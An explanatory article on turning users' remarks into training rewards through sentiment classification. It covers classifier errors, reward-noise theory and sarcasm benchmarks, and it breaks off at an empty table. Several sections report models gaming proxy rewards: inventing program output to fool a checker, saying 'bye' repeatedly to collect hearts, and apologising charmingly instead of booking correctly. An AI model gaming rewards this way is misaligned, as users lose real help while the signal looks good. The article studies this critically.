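# Sentiment classification as a proxy for human feedback: errors in turning remarks into rewards

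## How a remark becomes a reward

Sentiment classification automatically sorts texts into negative, neutral and positive. It is best known for summarising what people write about products, films or politicians, but some developers of AI systems also use it on the comments people make, in ordinary words, about what a system has just done. A learning algorithm could learn from these comments if they were numbers, so the developer runs each comment, or *reaction*, through a sentiment classifier, converts the label into a number called the *reward*, and trains the system to increase it. The label is a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure, in this case what the person thought of the work.

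Suppose a user asks an assistant to book appointments for "next Friday", always meaning the Friday of the following week, but the assistant books the coming Friday. After the third such booking, the user writes, "Great, that's the third time you've booked the wrong day." A classifier scores the remark by adding up word ratings from a list. "Great" has a high positive rating and "wrong" a weaker negative one, so the sum is above zero and the classifier labels the remark "positive". The developer's conversion table turns that label into a reward of +1. The learning algorithm applies the reward to the assistant's last action and makes that action more probable.

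The user's *intended verdict*, the judgement they meant the remark to convey, was "bad". The assistant is now slightly more likely to book the wrong Friday again. When a pipeline mistakes a reaction to a failure for approval, the result is a *false accept*.

### Why the algorithm needs a number

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each moment the system is in some *state* and can choose from a set of *actions*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy collects the most reward over the long run. For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

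The number enters where the policy changes. In the simplest methods, known as policy-gradient methods, the algorithm works out which small change to the system's parameters would make the last action more probable, and multiplies that change by the reward:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × direction that favours the last action

A positive reward makes the action more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a reward of zero leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose the assistant initially chooses each of the two Fridays half the time, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the common "softmax" policy, which turns a preference score for each option into a probability. If it books the coming Friday, a single reward of +1 raises the probability of that choice to about 52.5%, while a reward of −1 lowers it to about 47.5%. The formula accepts feedback only as a single number,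 so a remark must be converted into one before the formula can use it.

### Where the numbers usually come from

Most systems that learn from people collect a numerical reward from them more or less directly. Najar and Chetouani list feedback given as a value between −1 and 1, as either −1 or 1, as "correct" or "wrong", or as praise from a fixed set of words such as "Good!" and "Bravo!". People have given this feedback through buttons, speech, gestures and electrodes on the scalp. A person can also compare two attempts and pick the better one. An algorithm then uses many such choices to infer a reward function that would explain them.

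Giving feedback takes attention. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier studies in which people grew frustrated and bored when a learning system kept asking them questions. Some participants reported that they had started to "turn their brain off". Judging an action is still a chore that someone must agree to do, but it takes less effort than advising on one, as Bignold and colleagues point out, because the judge need not know the right answer.

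Developers can infer approval or disapproval from what users say in ordinary conversation, such as an annoyed user's complaint, instead of asking for ratings. This evidence, called *implicit feedback*, requires no extra work from users and could provide far more data. Ratings exist only where someone stopped to give one, whereas any conversation in which the user replies contains text to score, including conversations from before anyone thought of training on them.

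Remarks lack the fixed meaning of a feedback button. The designer of a thumbs-down button decides what it means and can tell the user, but designers and users have no agreed code for remarks. Najar and Chetouani describe converting human advice into an internal representation as a separate step, and note that designers have often written that conversion by hand, ahead of time. The designer of a sentiment pipeline does this too, by deciding that pleasant words mean approval of whatever the system did last.

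### Three ways to compute sentiment

The oldest method still in use is a word list with rules. A widely used example is VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning), which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built for social media posts. They collected over 9,000 candidate words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms, had ten people rate each on a scale from −4 to +4, and kept the roughly 7,500 that had a nonzero average rating and enough agreement among raters. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

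Five rules then adjust the ratings for punctuation, capital letters, modifiers such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. Hutto, Klein and colleagues give the constants for the version in a common Python toolkit in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero. A negation multiplies a word's rating by −0.74, so "not great" comes to about −2.3. The program halves ratings before a "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5. It adds everything up and converts the total s to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula s/√(s² + 15). Hutto and Gilbert classify a text scoring between −0.05 and +0.05 as neutral.

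In the booking remark, "great" alone would give 3.1/√(3.1² + 15), or about +0.62. If the list rated "wrong" as low as "horrible", the total would be 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6 and the score about +0.15, which is still positive. An angrier user who ended the same sentence with three exclamation marks would raise the score to about +0.36, because the rule for emphasis strengthens whatever sign the words have already produced. The code makes little provision for irony beyond a few idioms with fixed scores, such as "yeah right" at −2.

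The reward also depends on the cut-off. vaderSentiment's documentation page *About the Scoring* gives ±0.5 as typical thresholds, ten times the values in Hutto and Gilbert's paper. With those thresholds, both versions of the complaint would be neutral, and the reward would be 0 instead of +1.

VADER did its original job well. In sorting tweets into the three classes, it reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of true cases that were found, and 1 is perfect.) But the standard of correctness was the average rating of twenty people who judged how positive or negative each tweet was. Hutto and Gilbert did not test whether VADER could tell if a writer approved of somebody's work, so the high score does not show that it can.

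A trained classifier needs no hand-written rules. The developer gathers texts that people have labelled negative, neutral or positive, and a learning algorithm finds which features go with which label. For a new text, the classifier typically returns three probabilities that add up to one, and the largest decides the label. Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER with the standard types of their day, such as naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence, and support vector machines, which look for a boundary between the classes. VADER did as well or better on three out of four kinds of text, even where the trained models were working on the kind of text they had learned from. The comparison is dated, since developers now usually start from a large pretrained neural network. One drawback that Hutto and Gilbert listed is less dated. A trained classifier depends on its training texts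 to contain the features it will meet later, and film reviews, for example, contain few remarks about calendar bookings.

A prompted language model needs no separate training step. The developer writes an instruction, such as to label the user's message negative, neutral or positive in one word, and pastes in the message. The prompt can also include the earlier conversation, so the model can take the two previous wrong bookings into account, which a word list does not. The developer can also ask the model a different question, such as whether the user was satisfied with the last booking. This is no longer sentiment classification in the strict sense, although the output may look the same.

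### From the label to the reward

The usual conversion is −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and +1 for positive. This keeps only the *polarity* of the remark, so the learning algorithm has no access to the words "third time" or "wrong day", which were the useful part.

In the simple update above, a reward of 0 changes nothing, but many algorithms first subtract the expected reward. If the assistant has been averaging +0.6 and a user replies "OK, and what about Tuesday?", the neutral label's reward of 0 becomes −0.6, and the algorithm makes a good reply less probable. A developer who wants remarks that express no verdict to have no effect has to *abstain*, which means assigning no reward and leaving the exchange out of the update.

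One variant keeps the classifier's continuous score, so the booking complaint gets +0.15 and does less damage than it would with a full +1. Another uses only two classes and either merges the neutral remarks into one of them or discards them. A third adds a *reward model*, a second program trained on past conversations to predict, from the conversation and the system's reply, which label the user's reaction would get. The reward model can score replies that no user has seen, so the system can be trained on many more replies than people reacted to. However, it also learns any systematic errors in the labels.

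Developers also use sentiment classifiers for a different purpose, which is to train text generators to write cheerful text, such as favourable film reviews. In that case, the classifier scores the *system's own* output, and positive sentiment is the goal. When the classifier scores the *user's* reaction, positive sentiment has value only as evidence that the system did something right. A booking assistant that got users to write "great" more often without booking the right day would be rewarded despite failing at its task.

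### From buttons to words

The idea of using human approval as a reward is older than the chat systems people now apply it to. In an early case from 2001, Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, used feedback from the people there as the reward in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In 2007 Kim and Scassellati used the same method as the sentiment pipeline, but on sound instead of text. According to Najar and Chetouani's summary, they trained a classifier to sort a teacher's tone of voice into two classes and converted the result into a numerical reward.

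Later work most often refers back to a framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a program by giving it positive and negative signals as it played Tetris. By its third game the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it reached that level about ten times faster than the best programs of the time that learned on their own. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the method in full. The program learns a model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), an early reward model that predicts how much approval action a in state s will receive. After each signal, the program corrects the model by the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If there is no signal, it makes no correction, because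 the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped because the program was already good enough.

Knox and Stone allowed feedback through push-buttons, a spoken "yes" or "no", or any other signal that a program can convert to a scalar, a single number for approval or disapproval. In principle, the sentiment of a typed remark is such a signal.

TAMER assumes that a trainer's feedback on an action does not depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with a virtual dog that was supposed to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50. In the last round every dog took the same mediocre route, but the sign of the feedback on its first step depended on how the dog had behaved before. The median rating was +24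 among participants whose dog had previously walked straight across the green, −23.5 among those whose dog had always taken the mediocre route, and −18 among those whose dog had taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action, the difference between its value and the value of the learner's usual behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's numerical feedback in place of the advantage when it updates the policy. As a good action becomes habitual, its advantage shrinks to zero, and the trainer's praise may fade too. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft. The finding makes it harder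 to infer approval from conversation. A "great" from someone whose assistant usually fails may mean only that this attempt was better than the last, and a user who no longer says "great" may have come to expect good work.

In TAMER and COACH, the trainer still knew that the signals were for training and gave them in a form the designer had chosen. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let the teacher type any comment instead. One person steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes of hidden value, while the teacher, who could see the values, commented. Sumers and colleagues gave each comment a sentiment score and inferred from the scores which shapes the teacher valued. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" scored −10, which were reasonable, but "Top left would have been better" also scored +17, even though it criticised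 the player's choice.

That last comment criticises the robot's route and praises a different one. Sumers and colleagues could use it because their method also identified the *target* of each remark and so credited the +17 to the top left corner. They regarded finding the target as the hard part, since ready-made tools such as VADER could already supply the sentiment. A pipeline that passes on only the polarity would have rewarded the robot for going to the wrong corner.

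## What labelling errors do to the reward, in theory

A pipeline that ignores what a remark is about will sometimes reward the wrong action. Rewards can also be wrong because the classifier misreads a remark, or because a user praises a job without knowing that it failed. These errors need different fixes, and how much harm they do depends largely on whether the system's own behaviour can cause them.

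### Three sources of error

The most obvious fault is misread sentiment, as when a word list gives the complaint about the third wrong booking a positive score.

In other cases the classifier identifies the user's feeling correctly, but the feeling doesn't reflect the quality of the output. For example, "positive" is a fair label for both of the following remarks, but neither is a reason to reward the assistant. "Thanks anyway, I'll ring the clinic myself" is a friendly response to a failure. "I'm so excited about this trip!" expresses delight with the trip and no opinion of the booking.

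Finally, the user may be mistaken. For example, a user might thank the assistant for booking an appointment, then learn a week later that the clinic never received the booking. The user meant the praise and the classifier read it correctly, so the reward was +1. But the *true outcome*, whether the output did what the user wanted, was bad.

A better sentiment classifier fixes only the misreadings. Even a perfect one would label the polite thanks positive, because they are positive. To catch them, the developer has to replace sentiment with another proxy, such as whether the user was satisfied with the booking. If the user has not noticed a mistake, the developer cannot detect it from the remark and needs other information, such as the clinic's calendar.

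In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of programs that grade language models' answers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly distinguish errors in applying a standard from errors in the standard itself, and note that a better judge reduces only the former. In one study they describe, a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend, but other judges, working without the list, still preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts.

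### Errors at a constant rate

Training consists of many small updates, so what counts first is the average reward that a verdict earns. For an intended verdict v, this is

expected reward for v = sum over labels of r(label) × P(label given v)

where r(label) is the number in the developer's conversion table and P(label given v) is the share of reactions with verdict v that receive the label. Suppose the classifier labels 70% of complaints negative, 10% neutral and 20% positive. A complaint then earns −0.7 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.5 on average, instead of −1. The full table of these shares is a *confusion matrix*, which Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, used to describe noisy rewards. The formula holds whatever caused the mismatch. If v stands for the true outcome instead of the intended verdict, it covers the user's own mistakes too.

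In the simplest case there are two verdicts, +1 and −1, and the pipeline flips a fixed share e of them, regardless of what the system did. Then

expected reward for v = (1 − e)v + e(−v) = (1 − 2e)v

If rewards are +1 or −1 and the classifier mislabels approvals and complaints at the same rate, e = 0.2, an approval produces an average reward of +0.6 and a complaint −0.6. Every behaviour's average reward shrinks by the same factor, so the best behaviour still ranks first and the system still learns it, but from a weaker signal. At e = 0.5 every behaviour's average reward is zero, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

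Real classifiers rarely make both mistakes equally often. Let f be the share of complaints that the pipeline accepts as approval, and m the share of approvals that it takes for complaints. The same calculation gives

expected reward for v = (1 − f − m)v + (f − m)

The first bracket, often called J after Youden's index, takes the place of 1 − 2e. If f = 0.4 and m = 0.1, J is 0.5, and on average approval earns +0.8 and a complaint earns −0.2, so approval still earns more. The second bracket adds 0.3 to both rewards, which makes no difference when the algorithm compares replies to the same request but will matter in longer conversations.

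Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole training run. In their model, a system gives a bad answer with probability p, and a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt changes p at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Since everything else in the expression is positive, the sign of J decides whether bad answers die out or take over, and its size affects only the speed. To test this, they trained a small language model to write Python programs while corrupting the rewards on purpose. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below, as the model predicts.

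A developer who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage. In the symmetric case, Wang, Liu and Li's correction divides the reward by 1 − 2e, which restores the correct average but makes the reward noisier. By their bound, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 for e = 0.2 and 25 for e = 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a variant that needs only the rate at which a checker rejects correct answers.

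The error rates are hard to estimate for reactions. Wang, Liu and Li estimate error rates from repeated observations of the same action, assuming its true reward never changes. That assumption may not hold for reactions, because two users may honestly disagree about the same reply.

The result about order also depends on there being only two verdicts. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that a general confusion matrix can change which policy is optimal. This can happen when some remarks contain no verdict. Suppose a classifier reads every approval and every complaint correctly but labels half of the no-verdict remarks positive and the other half neutral, so that such a remark gets +0.5 on average. One style of reply draws 60% approval and 40% complaints, so its true average is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which the classifier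 measures correctly. A blander style draws 10% approval and 90% remarks with no verdict. If no verdict counts as 0, its true average is 0.10, but its measured average is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. The system therefore learns the blander style, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both styles.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

All of this assumes that a complaint is equally likely to be labelled as approval whatever the system did to provoke it. That is doubtful for conversational remarks, because people are more or less polite depending on how they have just been treated.

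Two hypothetical versions of the booking assistant differ in how many users they satisfy and how they treat the others. Version A satisfies 60% of its users, but it is curt, and only 10% of its dissatisfied users thank it. Version B satisfies 50%, but it apologises charmingly, and 60% of its dissatisfied users thank it. The classifier labels satisfied users and anyone who says thanks as positive, and everyone else as negative.

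| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied, but say thanks | Dissatisfied and say so | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 4% | 36% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Version B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Training on the measured averages would turn A into B, and one user in ten would go from satisfied to dissatisfied.

The label is wrong for 4% of A's users and 30% of B's. Both rates are well below one half, and J is well above zero for both versions (0.9 and 0.4). If each version handles half of the conversations, the classifier is right 83% of the time. The order still reverses, because B's errors add more undeserved reward than A's. A better sentiment classifier would not change this either, because the thanks were genuine.

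### Accuracy when approval is rare

As the 83% shows, accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a reward, and it becomes a worse one when few reactions are approving. Suppose that 10 out of 100 reactions express approval, and the classifier catches 8 of them but wrongly accepts 9 of the other 90. It has classified 89 reactions correctly, one fewer than a program that never detects approval. Of the 17 reactions it accepted, only 8, or 47%, express approval.

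The same classifier looks much better on a balanced test set. With 50 approvals among 100 reactions, it would catch 40 and wrongly accept 5, so that 89% of the accepted reactions would be genuine. A developer who chose the classifier on the strength of such a test would be in for a surprise. (These rates are invented; simulations with a known outcome provide measured ones.)

The harm depends on the training method. Some developers train the system to imitate only the replies labelled as approved, and in this example more than half of those replies would not have earned approval. An algorithm that compares average rewards is less affected. J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the averages are still in the right order, provided that the error rates are the same for every behaviour. Gupta and Joshi found some studies that recommend putting the purity of accepted examples first and others that recommend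 maximising J.

### Neutral remarks and silence

A developer who gives neutral remarks a reward of 0, halfway between −1 and +1, assumes that a neutral remark is worth exactly as much as an even chance of praise or complaint. This may be about right for "It's all right, I suppose", but it makes little sense for a remark that contains no verdict. A classifier may also label "Right time, wrong day" as neutral because its two halves cancel, though the booking was a failure.

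If most users complain and the assistant's average reward is −0.2, a reply that draws only neutral remarks, scored as 0, beats that average. The assistant can get such remarks by being too vague for anyone to judge. Counting neutral remarks as positive would reward vagueness even more.

When a user stops writing, there are no words to classify, so a developer who fills in the missing label with 0 or −1 is treating silence as a judgement. The user may have stopped because the booking was perfect or because they gave up and phoned instead.

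Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put this into a formula, using the example of a user who may copy an answer. What the developer observes is

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer and T is 1 if the user is in a position to act on it. A copy (Y = 1) requires both. An answer that nobody copied may have been disliked, or liked by somebody who had no use for a copy. T also varies with the kind of conversation. People copy good factual answers into documents, but they rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will learn that chatting is worse than stating facts. This is *selection bias*, in which the people and occasions that produce feedback are not typical of the rest.

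To correct for this, Wang and colleagues estimate the probability that the user liked each answer and the probability that the user would act. Each uncopied answer then counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, in proportion to those estimates. They tested the method on three collections of explicitly rated answers, hiding some of the ratings as if most users had stayed silent. A reward model trained with silence counted as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true preferences. With the correction, it explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

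This is good evidence that treating silence as dislike does harm, and weaker evidence that a developer can repair the damage in practice. The silence was simulated, and the method is guaranteed to be unbiased only if its estimated probabilities are right, which is difficult to check from copies alone. A 30% copy rate could mean that 30% of users liked the answer and all of them copied it, but it could equally mean that 60% liked it and half of them copied it. The formula also assumes that users copy only answers they like, so it doesn't account for false accepts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave false accepts to later work.

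Both satisfied and dissatisfied users can write reactions, so selection affects both groups. If an assistant satisfies 80 out of 100 users, and a tenth of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied ones write something, the developer receives 8 approvals (+1) and 10 complaints (−1). Even a perfect classifier would produce an average reward of about −0.11 from these remarks, although four out of five users were satisfied.

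### Why a surplus of praise can prolong a conversation

When a single reply is rewarded on its own, only differences in reward matter. In a conversation, reward adds up over the turns, so it also matters whether the typical turn earns more or less than zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) identified a "positive circuits" problem in tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal. Human trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. If they give some approval even when the learner is wandering, a learner that plans ahead can collect more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal and ending the task.

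Labelling errors can produce the same surplus even when users are not generous. With the rates used above, f = 0.4 and m = 0.1, a turn that pleases exactly half of the users earns +0.3 on average instead of 0. Suppose a clarifying question is such a turn, and making the booking earns +1 and ends the conversation. Each turn of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the *discount factor* γ, so asking questions for ever is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). This is 3 when γ = 0.9, three times the value of making the booking, but only 0.6 when γ = 0.5, in which case the assistant books at once. The break-even point is γ = 0.7.

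Knox and Stone's experiments supported heavy discounting in tasks of this kind, but a learner that hardly looks ahead has trouble with anything that requires planning. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, they removed the end of the task, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off reward. This reduced the problem and in some cases solved it, and learners that valued future reward did well. The surplus of praise caused trouble again when they switched to an updating scheme that concentrated on situations near the learner's current one, as a larger task would require.

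Another solution is to stop adding up the feedback. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, cites earlier findings that critique is more efficient as information about the right action than as a reward. Under this approach, a tenth "good" for the same clarifying question would make the assistant more confident that the question was appropriate, without adding to its reward.

### How training finds the errors

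A behaviour's measured reward is its true value plus any labelling error. An algorithm that maximises measured reward therefore favours both good behaviour and behaviour with errors that raise its reward, and it cannot distinguish between them. As training continues, these errors become more common, so a false-accept rate measured before training is no longer accurate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on long sums, using a checker that was correct except for one planted fault, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and invent its output.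 Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker.

Both words earned the same undeserved reward, but their effects differed because they appeared in answers of different quality. Egashira and colleagues measured this as the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, the average amount by which answers containing it are truly better or worse than the rest. Common triggers led to a plateau when they went with good answers and to a collapse when they went with bad ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could learn to exploit them. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of harm. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the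 models steadily towards over- or underestimating. Planted errors that rejected correct answers mostly delayed learning, since the models found ways around them.

Arithmetic problems involve no user, so the parallel with user reactions is only an analogy. The equivalent of a trigger word would be any habit of the assistant that makes dissatisfied users sound pleased. If the habit accompanies good work, as reading the date back to the user might, a plateau is likely. A charming apology given instead of a correct booking seems closer to the "python" case.

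Something similar has happened with real users, though the proxy was a click and not a sentiment label. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chat assistant would receive a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand did. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained directly for hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

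Han and colleagues then added the predicted hearts to the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested the result on live users. In the version with the greatest weight on hearts, users gave 28% more of them, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant learned to say "bye" and sometimes repeated it turn after turn to users who had typed "ok" or gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so here the proxy favoured ending the conversation, the opposite of a positive circuit. The reward model predicted hearts correctly, but hearts did not measure whether a reply had helped.

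### Whether noise averages out

People usually defend cheap labels by arguing that individual errors cancel over thousands of conversations. The (1 − 2e) result shows why this is largely correct for random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a language model on mathematics problems with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. The model still scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards.

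The tolerance has limits even for random errors. In the same experiment, another model collapsed when the share was 30%, although in theory it should only have learned more slowly. In a different study, reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual answers, rather than of whole groups of answers to the same question, lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 percentage points. Slower learning also becomes a permanent loss when the training budget is fixed. And although in theory only J should matter, false accepts did more damage than wrongful rejections at the same J in Rad and colleagues' experiments.

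The larger problem is that the defence assumes the errors are random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the experiments behind it generally corrupt rewards at random, whereas a real checker's faults persist from one answer to the next. Averaging removes only the scatter around the measured mean. After ten conversations, the developer comparing versions A and B might still pick A by luck. After ten thousand, the measured averages will be very close to 0.28 and 0.60, and the developer will almost certainly pick B.

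Persistent errors do not always do serious damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a set of programming tests regularly passed faulty programs, which inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The model never learned to produce more of the faulty programs that passed. A speech recognition error that garbles the user's "great" is probably harmless in the same way, since it has little to do with what the assistant did. Rewarding the assistant when a user thanks it for an apology could do more harm, because the assistant can earn more reward by apologising more.

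## Tests of sentiment classifiers on sarcasm, politeness and context

The booking examples used invented error rates. Researchers have measured how often classifiers misread sarcasm, negation and other difficult language, but mostly on tweets, forum posts and reviews. People write those for other people, so the measured rates do not apply directly to remarks addressed to an AI system. The tests are more useful for showing which remarks are hard to classify, and why.

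The table gives a constructed example of each difficulty. The "likely label" is the one expected from a simple classifier that sees only the remark. A strong language model would probably label some of these remarks correctly.

| Difficulty | Remark to the booking assistant | Likely label | Intended verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Lovely, I do enjoy an empty waiting room." | Positive | Bad | +1 instead of −1 |
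| Negation | "I wouldn't say, after three attempts, that this is great." | Positive | Bad | +1 instead of −1 |
| Comparison | "The old version was better at this." | Positive | Bad | +1 instead of −1 |
| Mixed remark | "Great reminder, wrong day." | Positive | Bad | +1 instead of −1 |
| Feeling about something else | "I dread ringing that awful clinic, so I'll leave it to you from now on." | Negative | Good | −1 instead of +1 |
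| Very short reply | "No." (after "Does anything need changing?") | Negative | Good | −1 instead of +1 |
| Indirect complaint | "That's not quite the Friday I had in mind." | Neutral | Bad | 0 instead of −1 |
| Polite refusal | "Thank you, you're very kind, but I'll book it myself." | Positive | Bad | +1 instead of −1 |
| Regional idiom | "Yeah, nah." (Australian English for a mild "no") | Neutral | Bad | 0 instead of −1 |

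### Sarcasm

A sarcastic remark means something different from its literal meaning, often the opposite. *Sarcasm-R1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who reports a sprained ankle and adds that Tuesday is going "so swimmingly". A reader can notice that the cheerful phrase clashes with the painful event because both are in the post.

In feedback, the bad event is usually something the assistant did, so the user has no reason to describe it again. The remark about the empty waiting room is sarcastic only if the assistant booked a day when the clinic was closed. A classifier given only the remark has the pleasant half of the contrast but no information about the booking. People have the same difficulty. The review *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (2022) reports that Wallace and colleagues noticed that the Reddit comments their classifier got wrong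 were also the ones for which human annotators frequently asked for more context.

Many sarcasm tests take their labels from third-party annotators or from hashtags like "#sarcasm". A classifier can then score well by agreeing with annotators even where they misunderstood the writer, but a reward should reflect what the writer meant. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition, iSarcasmEval, in which the writers labelled their own texts and rephrased the sarcastic ones without sarcasm.

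The English test set had 1,400 texts, 200 of them sarcastic, and the measure was the F1 score for the sarcastic class. The best of 43 teams reached 0.605 by combining three pretrained language models. A standard BERT model (an early pretrained language model) reached 0.348. Labeling every text sarcastic would have scored 0.25. If the winning system's two kinds of error were about equally common, it missed roughly 79 of the 200 sarcastic texts and wrongly labeled about as many sincere texts sarcastic.

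It may be impossible to recover some of the labels from the text alone. *iSarcasm* (2019) is an earlier collection of 4,484 tweets, also labeled by the people who wrote them. Human annotators matched those labels with an F-score of only 0.616. The two test sets differ, so the scores don't show whether people or programs are better at detecting sarcasm.

Yang and colleagues later tested four general-purpose language models on five public collections. The models had no special training for the task but were prompted to reason before answering. They received each text without preceding conversation. The last four columns give accuracy.

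| Collection | Share sarcastic | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh (tweets) | 45.1% | 82.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| SARC (political comments) | 50.0% | 74.1% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% |
| IAC-V2 (online arguments) | 50.0% | 73.0% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 78.4% |
| SemEval-2018 (tweets) | 48.1% | 69.0% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| iSarcasm (tweets labelled by their writers) | 21.9% | 76.0% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 80.4% |

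The scores in the bottom row are less impressive than they look, because only 21.9% of the texts were sarcastic and a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would be right 78.1% of the time. A fairer measure is macro-F1, which gives the sarcastic and sincere classes equal weight. The four general-purpose models had macro-F1 scores between 59.4% and 65.7%, while Yang and colleagues' own model, which they trained on sarcasm, reached 72.3%. The competition's 0.605 is not comparable with these scores because it covers only the sarcastic class. Developers have since replaced all four general-purpose models with stronger ones, which may do better.

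Showing the classifier the preceding conversation should help, because it contains the missing half of the contrast, but the results are mixed. Yang and colleagues cite work by Nimase and Hong (2024) in which adding contextual cues one after another substantially improved sarcasm recognition. But *MuSaG* (2025), a German collection with several kinds of recorded material, reports that performance dropped to chance when the models received the surrounding utterances along with the one they had to judge. It suggests that the models failed to identify which utterance the question was about. In one case, a neighbouring sentence that merely sounded sarcastic apparently led three out of four models to misjudge a sincere one.

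A feedback pipeline could fail in the same way, by scoring last week's complaint when today's remark is what matters. Even the right context may not be enough. *MuVaC* (2026) found that open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, without training for the task, did much worse than specialised systems on sarcasm in dialogues. It attributed this to the missing tone of voice, which typed feedback cannot supply. There seems to be no direct comparison of how a current model reads the same remarks to an assistant with and without the earlier turns.

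When a sentiment classifier misses sarcasm, the reward will probably reflect the literal meaning of the words. Abu Farha and colleagues cite a 2014 competition in which sentiment classification was significantly worse on sarcastic tweets than on others. Adding a sarcasm detector and reversing the label of every remark it flags can easily make the rewards worse if sarcasm is rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 remarks are sarcastic and the detector is right about 80% of both the sarcastic and the sincere ones. It flags 16 sarcastic remarks and 196 sincere ones, so reversing the labels would repair at most 16 rewards and could spoil up to 196. Leaving out the flagged remarks is safer but loses about a fifth of the data.

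### Negation, comparison and mixed remarks

A single accuracy figure can hide a systematic fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. The tester writes a sentence template to test one ability, such as handling negation, fills it with different words to produce many simple test sentences, and counts how many the classifier gets wrong.

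The tests covered commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as they were in November 2019, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The research models were trained on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences with only positive and negative labels, and classified 92.7% and 94.8% of its test sentences correctly. The percentages below are failure rates on sentences of each type.

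| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
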